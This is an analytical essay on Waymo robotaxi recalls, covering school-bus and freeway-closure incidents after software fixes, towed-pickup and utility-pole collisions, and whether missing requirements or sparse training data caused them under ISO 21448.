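On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, but it kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. Waymo responded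 that it had received no citations since March.

"Most" is less informative than it sounds, because Waymo's cars have driven much farther since the fix than they did with the defect. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or 18 million miles in total. How many miles to compare this with depends on when NHTSA stopped counting:

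- If it counted until November 2026, the later period contains about 35 school weeks. At an average of 3.5 million miles a week, that is roughly 120 million miles. A fix that changed nothing would then leave about 87% of the incidents in the later period.
- If it counted only until the end of March 2026, there are about 16 school weeks. At three million miles a week, that is 48 million miles, and a useless fix would leave about 73% of the incidents in the later period.

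The rate of incidents fell considerably after the fix if "most" means 55%, but not at all if it means 90%. Both comparisons assume that all the earlier incidents came from the defective release and that people were equally likely to report an incident in both periods. The second assumption is doubtful because school districts may have started looking more carefully.

Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the fix, but this doesn't prove that the defect Waymo described in the recall remained. A car might also pass a bus because it failed to recognise the flashing lights, for example, and a correct fix for the original defect would not prevent that. NHTSA's query should help to distinguish between these explanations.

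### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls are the clearest case of an inadequate remedy. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

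Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For instance, a car might move into a closed lane to avoid a fast vehicle. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

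Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo installed another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

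Waymo evidently did not think the June update worked well enough, since it filed another recall in November and took its cars off freeways. Waymo described the November defect as cars entering closed lanes in unusual circumstances, and a closed lane with cones is very close to what the June update was supposed to help the cars recognise. The defects could still be different, as the November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo has also not published its freeway mileage, so the June update may have reduced the rate of entries.

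The entries also clustered, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. This looks like the common-cause problem from December 2023 on a larger scale, because a freeway closure may last all night while more cars with the same software arrive.

Waymo's recall practice has also changed. It filed the first four recalls only after every car had the new software, but it filed three of the four 2026 recalls before it had finished installing a permanent remedy. In the flood and November freeway recalls, it instead relied on keeping the cars away from the hazard. Such restrictions are crude, but they can take effect within hours and do not require the software to recognise anything new.

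### Whether the tow and pole failures came back

Neither of the 2024 failures appears to have led to another recall, since none of the six later recalls concerns a towed vehicle that stays out of line with the truck towing it, or a car driving into a standing pole. NHTSA opened a recall query into the school bus remedy, but does not appear to have opened one into either of the 2024 remedies.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because another light contact with a towed pickup might lead to a crash report but not a recall. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes. A near miss would probably appear only in Waymo's own data.

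The rarer the towed-pickup situation is, the weaker the evidence that the lack of known repeats provides for the fix. On the earlier central estimate, Waymo's cars would have met about 32 more vehicles like it by the end of June 2026. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of avoiding a collision with all of them would be practically zero. At the low end of the range, with about one expected encounter, that chance would be about 37%, so the lack of a repeat would be very weak evidence. If the situation is exceptionally rare, as Waymo claims, it is harder to show from road experience that the fix works.

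There is somewhat more reason to think the remedy for the pole collision works, because Waymo changed both the software and the map. That remedy is also probably tested more often, since Waymo's cars are likely to pull over in alleys lined with poles much more often than they encounter badly towed pickups. The broken street sign that a Waymo car hit in Chandler in November 2024 was lying in the road, so that collision was a different kind of failure.

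Waymo has also replaced the software many times since 2024, and the school-bus defect shows that a new release can introduce new mistakes. A change to the prediction software could accidentally undo the fix for towed vehicles. Waymo replays real drives with each new release, which offers some protection. If those drives include the two approaches to the pickup and the pullover in the alley, Waymo would probably notice the old mistakes in simulation before the release reached its cars.

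## Whether requirements and training data had left these situations out

A common explanation for the two 2024 recalls is that Waymo's cars met situations that no requirement or dataset had covered. Waymo encouraged this explanation for the towed pickup, which it called exceptionally rare, but made no such claim about the pole. The explanation is hard to test because Waymo has not published its internal requirements or the data behind its fifth-generation software, and did not report the cause of the defect in either recall filing. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of Waymo's crash reports, the test scenarios it has published, and the labels in public driving datasets.

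### Three possible explanations

Waymo may never have written a requirement that covered these situations, in which case engineers had no reason to design or test for them. The training data may instead have held too few examples for the software to learn the right response. A requirement may also have applied and the system failed to meet it, which would contradict the common reading that these situations were left out.

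More than one of these can be true of the same crash. Suppose Waymo required its software to forecast the position of any towed vehicle to within half a metre, but the training data contained only vehicles that followed neatly behind their tow trucks. The limited data would explain the software's error, but the software would also have failed to meet the requirement, which somebody should have noticed before the crash.

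It also matters how general the requirement is. A company can have a general requirement for the whole car, such as "do not hit fixed objects", but lack a specific one for a single component, such as "the map must include a hard road edge in front of a pole". Waymo's *Safety Report* defines a safety requirement as one that reduces the risk of an identified hazard, or that comes from a regulator or a published standard. Under that definition, a hazard that nobody has identified gets a safety requirement only if an outside rule happens to cover it.

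### All three crashes happened inside the ODD

Waymo answered "Yes" when asked whether its cars were within their operational design domain (ODD) in the two pickup collisions. The crash report NHTSA published on the pole collision contains the same answer. Companies may keep this answer confidential, but Waymo did not. By Waymo's account, then, the cars were operating in conditions they were designed for.

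A scene is inside Waymo's ODD if its location, road type, speed, weather and time of day all qualify. The first pickup collision happened in Phoenix, on an ordinary street, at 35 mph, on a clear morning. These conditions don't cover what the vehicle ahead is doing, so the scene would have been inside the ODD whether that vehicle was a bus or a pickup travelling backwards. An ODD defined this way can include situations that nobody at Waymo had thought of.

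A company could list the permitted scenes instead, but the car would have to recognise when a scene was not on the list. Software that predicts a pickup towed at an angle will straighten out would probably treat it as an ordinary towed vehicle and keep driving. Exclusions work better for conditions that are easy to detect, such as a snowstorm, or easy to find on a map, such as a freeway.

The ODD entries are evidence against the broadest version of the common reading, because a company that includes a scene in its ODD is in effect claiming that its system can handle it. The entries don't show that any engineer had written a requirement for towed vehicles or poles.

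### Waymo's published test scenarios

The *Safety Report* lists 47 driving skills that Waymo tests, 28 that NHTSA recommended and 19 that Waymo added. Waymo also gives examples of its crash-avoidance tests. Neither list mentions a tow truck, a trailer, a towed vehicle or a pole, but some entries cover the crashes in general terms.

The pole collision is easier to match to the list than the truck collision. Skill 10, to "detect and respond to static obstacles in the path of the vehicle", covers a utility pole in the path of a pullover, and skill 4 is to move out of the travel lane and park. The crash involved both skills at once, and the list does not show which combinations Waymo tested. The 47 skills form 1,081 possible pairs and 16,215 possible groups of three, so a company can test every skill individually and still miss most combinations.

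For the pickup, the closest entry is a test in which the Waymo car approaches a slower vehicle travelling ahead at a constant speed. In another test, the car approaches a reversing vehicle. The pickup also travelled tail first, but it was moving the same way as the Waymo cars, whereas a reversing vehicle in traffic usually backs towards the car behind it.

In simulation, Waymo creates variations of its scenarios by "fuzzing", or altering the speed, path and position of the objects in them. Fuzzing a scenario with a slow vehicle ahead can make that vehicle faster, slower or further to one side. It wouldn't produce two linked vehicles, the second with its wheels turned, unless the original scenario contained a tow. Waymo can also build scenarios from scratch, but someone would first have to think of including a vehicle towed at an angle.

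Waymo's testers staged some strange situations, including people jumping out of canvas bags and portable toilets, and skateboarders lying on their boards. A badly towed pickup is no stranger than these, so Waymo might have tested one.

If a situation isn't on Waymo's lists, that is weak evidence that Waymo hadn't considered it, because Waymo called the lists illustrative and published them more than three years before the pickup collisions. The lists are better evidence of what Waymo had considered. They include school buses, work zones and people directing traffic, and Waymo later recalled its software over each of them.

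### How public datasets label towed vehicles and poles

Waymo has released some of its driving data to researchers as the Waymo Open Dataset. Waymo says this is only a fraction of the data it trains on and warns researchers not to use it to judge how real vehicles perform. The dataset does show which distinctions Waymo made in the data it released.

The part for perception research has three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Some of the data also have labels on individual camera pixels and lidar points. Both the camera and lidar labels include a "Pole" class, and the camera labels also include "Trailer".

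The part for prediction research is more relevant to the pickup. It consists of 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours, and its only object classes are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A pickup behind a tow truck would be labeled as a vehicle, and no label on the published list would show that another vehicle was pulling it.

The dataset could contain examples without labeling them, and with enough of these recorded movements, a prediction model could learn that two vehicles moving in a certain way will stay together. The likelier problem is that there are too few examples. At an average of 20 mph, 574 hours of driving covers about 11,500 miles. Using the earlier central estimate of one crooked tow per 8.3 million miles, the chance that the dataset contains one is about 1 in 700. The true chance may be higher because Waymo selected segments with interesting interactions.

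Waymo's private dataset is much larger, but the same estimate implies only two or three such encounters in 20 million miles, roughly the distance its cars had driven autonomously by 2021. A few recordings among millions would have little influence on a model unless engineers found them and gave them extra weight. Engineers can also make up for the shortage with simulated examples, but only of situations they know to simulate.

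At least one other dataset had a label for towed objects. *PandaSet* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset from San Francisco and Silicon Valley with 28 object classes. Scale AI's *Module pandaset.annotations*, the documentation for the dataset's labels, lists "Towed Object" as a separate class from "Pickup Truck". The annotators also recorded which way each object pointed and whether it was parked, stopped or moving.

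PandaSet dates from 2020, three years before the collisions, but it would have been little help with the Phoenix pickup. Its documentation does not specify whether a pickup on a tow truck's hook should be labeled as a towed object or a pickup truck, and it lists no label linking a towed object to the vehicle pulling it. The dataset is also less than 14 minutes long.

Some newer datasets are no better suited to this case. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines a trailer as a non-motorised vehicle designed for towing, which excludes a pickup. *DrivIng* (2026) has separate labels for car, truck and cyclist trailers, and for rigid and "bendy" buses and trucks, but no attribute for a car under tow. Both treat being towed as a feature of certain vehicle types, although almost any vehicle can be towed temporarily, including a pickup that has broken down.

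### Waymo's dataset of rare situations

In 2025, Waymo released a dataset of unusual driving situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) described its 4,021 segments in *WOD-E2E*, which show situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. To estimate that share, they used automatic rules and AI models to search 6.4 million miles of recent driving. The search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found.

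None of the criteria for the dataset's 11 categories mentions towed vehicles or poles. The criteria for "Special vehicles" mention only emergency vehicles, not tow trucks. "Foreign object debris" covers animals, debris that could damage the car, and abnormal roads such as flooded ones. A towed vehicle could still appear among the specially selected scenes or in the category for everything else.

The pickup was also much rarer than the dataset's threshold. If an encounter with a crooked tow lasts a quarter of a mile and happens once per 8.3 million miles, it makes up about 0.000003% of driving, or one ten-thousandth of the dataset's 0.03% threshold. But 0.03% is the combined share of all the unusual situations, and some of them may be nearly as rare as the pickup.

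The search method would find a kind of situation that nobody has thought to describe only by luck, which is directly relevant to the common reading. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for situations they could describe, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, and used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects. Both methods are good at finding more examples of a known kind of situation.

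Waymo released the dataset more than a year after the pickup collisions, so it doesn't show what the company's training data contained in 2023. The dataset is slight evidence that Waymo didn't treat towed vehicles as a major category of difficult situation, even after recalling its software over collisions with one.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that can arise without a malfunction. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed computer. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 adds incomplete requirements and technical limitations. These weaknesses may do no harm until the car meets a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition. For the pickup, that was a towed vehicle with its rear wheels turned, and for the pole, it was the combination of four conditions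 in Waymo's recall report.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The same pole can therefore be hazardous for one version of the software but not for the next.

Developers have to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and make dangerous behaviour in them less likely. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so they use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard also requires companies to monitor their systems in operation, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes, and some unknown scenarios will turn up only then.

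The towed pickup was most likely an unknown hazardous scenario until the morning of 11 December 2023. It became a known one when Waymo's engineers learned of it, and the software update was meant to make it harmless. The second collision happened shortly after the first, probably before any engineer had understood the scenario.

The pole collision is harder to classify. If Waymo's map specification already required an edge in front of poles, then Waymo knew that a pole in the roadway needed special treatment and presumably thought the edge was enough. The pole would then have been a known scenario that Waymo wrongly believed to be safe. The standard's four categories do not distinguish such a scenario from other known hazards.

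The answer also depends on how specifically the scenario is described. Pulling over beside a pole was surely a known situation, but pulling over beside one with no mapped edge and a low damage score may not have been. The pickup can likewise be described broadly as "a slower vehicle partly in the lane", which everyone knew about. A practical test is whether Waymo had written anything down that should have led someone to check the situation. It probably had for the pole, but there is no public sign that it had for a towed vehicle that stays crooked.

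*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) discusses a preliminary version of the standard. It gives inputs from outside the ODD as an example of known hazards and inputs unlike the training data as an example of unknown hazards. The towed pickup was probably unlike the training data. The utility pole fits neither example because it was an ordinary object inside the ODD.

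### The towed pickup

The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Kept Running After Two Cars Hit Same Pickup Truck* rejects the idea that the pickup was an edge case. It argues that everyone has seen towed vehicles, so a truck going backwards behind a tow truck would not have confused any human driver.

This is right about towing in general, and Waymo would have had a hard time defending software that had never encountered a tow truck. But the defect Waymo described concerned only towed vehicles that stay out of line with the tow truck, and most towed vehicles don't. Waymo's cars had presumably passed many ordinary tows without trouble, and that experience may even have strengthened the software's tendency to predict that towed vehicles straighten out.

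A recall by Cruise is better evidence against the common reading. In early 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. As the bus pulled out in front of the car, its front section went out of the car's view. According to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, the software had recognised that the bus could bend and predicted that the rear section would follow the front. The car then reacted to the predicted movement of the hidden front section and braked too late to avoid the rear section.

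Cruise traced the problem to a software release from January 2023 and had updated all the affected cars by 25 March. The recall followed in April, eight months before the Phoenix collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* lists the cause of the defect as "NR", as do Waymo's filings.

If Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would follow the tow truck like an ordinary trailer, its mistake was closely related to Cruise's. In both cases, an assumption about how linked vehicles move would have outweighed the measured motion of the part in the car's path. Waymo's engineers could have read the Cruise filing and asked which other linked vehicles might violate their own software's assumptions. A vehicle towed at an angle is one possible answer, though it is much easier to think of in hindsight. Nothing public shows whether they asked.

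The industry knew about the general hazard but probably not this version of it. Too little training data seems the most likely explanation for the wrong prediction. A missing requirement is also plausible, but only if it was one specific to towed vehicles that stay out of line.

### The utility pole

Waymo's training data is unlikely to have held too few poles for the software to recognise one. Poles stand along most city streets, the crash report that NHTSA published lists what the car hit as "Pole / Tree", and the Waymo Open Dataset has a class for them. The damage score also implies that the software had detected this pole.

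Waymo also seems to have had a requirement, since it implied in its recall report that the old map fell short of its specifications. A map that lacks a required edge is closer to an ordinary production mistake, like a missing bolt, than to an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation.

The common reading could still be correct for either of two reasons. Waymo gave no date for the specification, so it may have written it only after the crash. Or it may have had a rule for the map but none for the damage score, because its engineers relied on the map to keep cars away from poles. They would then have had no particular reason to check how the software scored a pole standing in the open.

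If a learned model produced the score, gaps in its training data could also have contributed, since that data may have included almost no examples of poles in a car's path.

| Explanation | Towed pickup | Utility pole |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement covered the case | Plausible for this way of towing, but not for slower vehicles in general | Unlikely for the map, possible for the damage score |
| The data held too few examples | Likely | Unlikely for recognising poles, possible for scoring them |
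| Waymo had a requirement and did not meet it | True of general requirements, no sign of a specific one | Likely for the map |

### Whether a general duty covered both

One objection is that most of this comparison is unnecessary, because a car must not hit anything it can see, whether a pickup or a pole. NHTSA took roughly this view in its 2024 investigation when it referred to objects that a competent driver would avoid. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, took a similar view after the bus crash. He did not expect Cruise's cars to run into the back of a city bus "under any conditions", according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023).

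On this view, a requirement always existed, and both Phoenix failures violated it. That seems correct as a judgement of the result, since passengers and regulators do not need to know whether Waymo had a document about towed pickups to conclude that its cars should not have hit one.

Engineers can't test a duty such as "do not hit the vehicle ahead" until they break it into cases by choosing a vehicle, a speed, a lane position, the lighting and so on. Eight such properties with five values each give 390,625 cases. Those cases include the towed pickup in Phoenix only if one of the properties is the angle between the direction a vehicle points and the direction it travels. That angle is close to zero for nearly every vehicle on the road, so a test engineer could easily use one number for both directions and never notice that a case was missing.

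The reply is a little too strong, because a company can test a general duty statistically by driving and counting collisions. This is slow for rare situations. To be 95% confident that its cars hit vehicles being towed at an angle less than once per 8.3 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 25 million miles without such a collision. At the fleet's pace in late 2023, that would have taken two and a half years, and every software update in that time could have changed the collision rate. By March 2026, the fleet was driving that far in about six weeks.

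Engineers can also build part of the duty into the car without listing cases. They could have the planner stay out of any space that a solid object occupies now, regardless of where the object is forecast to go. A strict rule like this would probably have prevented the pickup collisions, since the pickup was in the lane the whole time. But it would also make the car brake for vehicles that are about to leave its lane. Suppose a Waymo car at 35 mph comes up behind a car turning off the road at 10 mph. Braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, the Waymo car would have to start slowing about 31 metres away, even if the other car would be gone a second later. Forecasts are used largely to avoid such unnecessary braking, so a practical rule would have to rely on them to some extent.

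The rule would have prevented the collision with the pole only if the software classified the pole as solid. Engineers would still have to decide which objects a car may touch, such as plastic bags and leaves, and Waymo's software apparently treated the pole in the alley as one of them.
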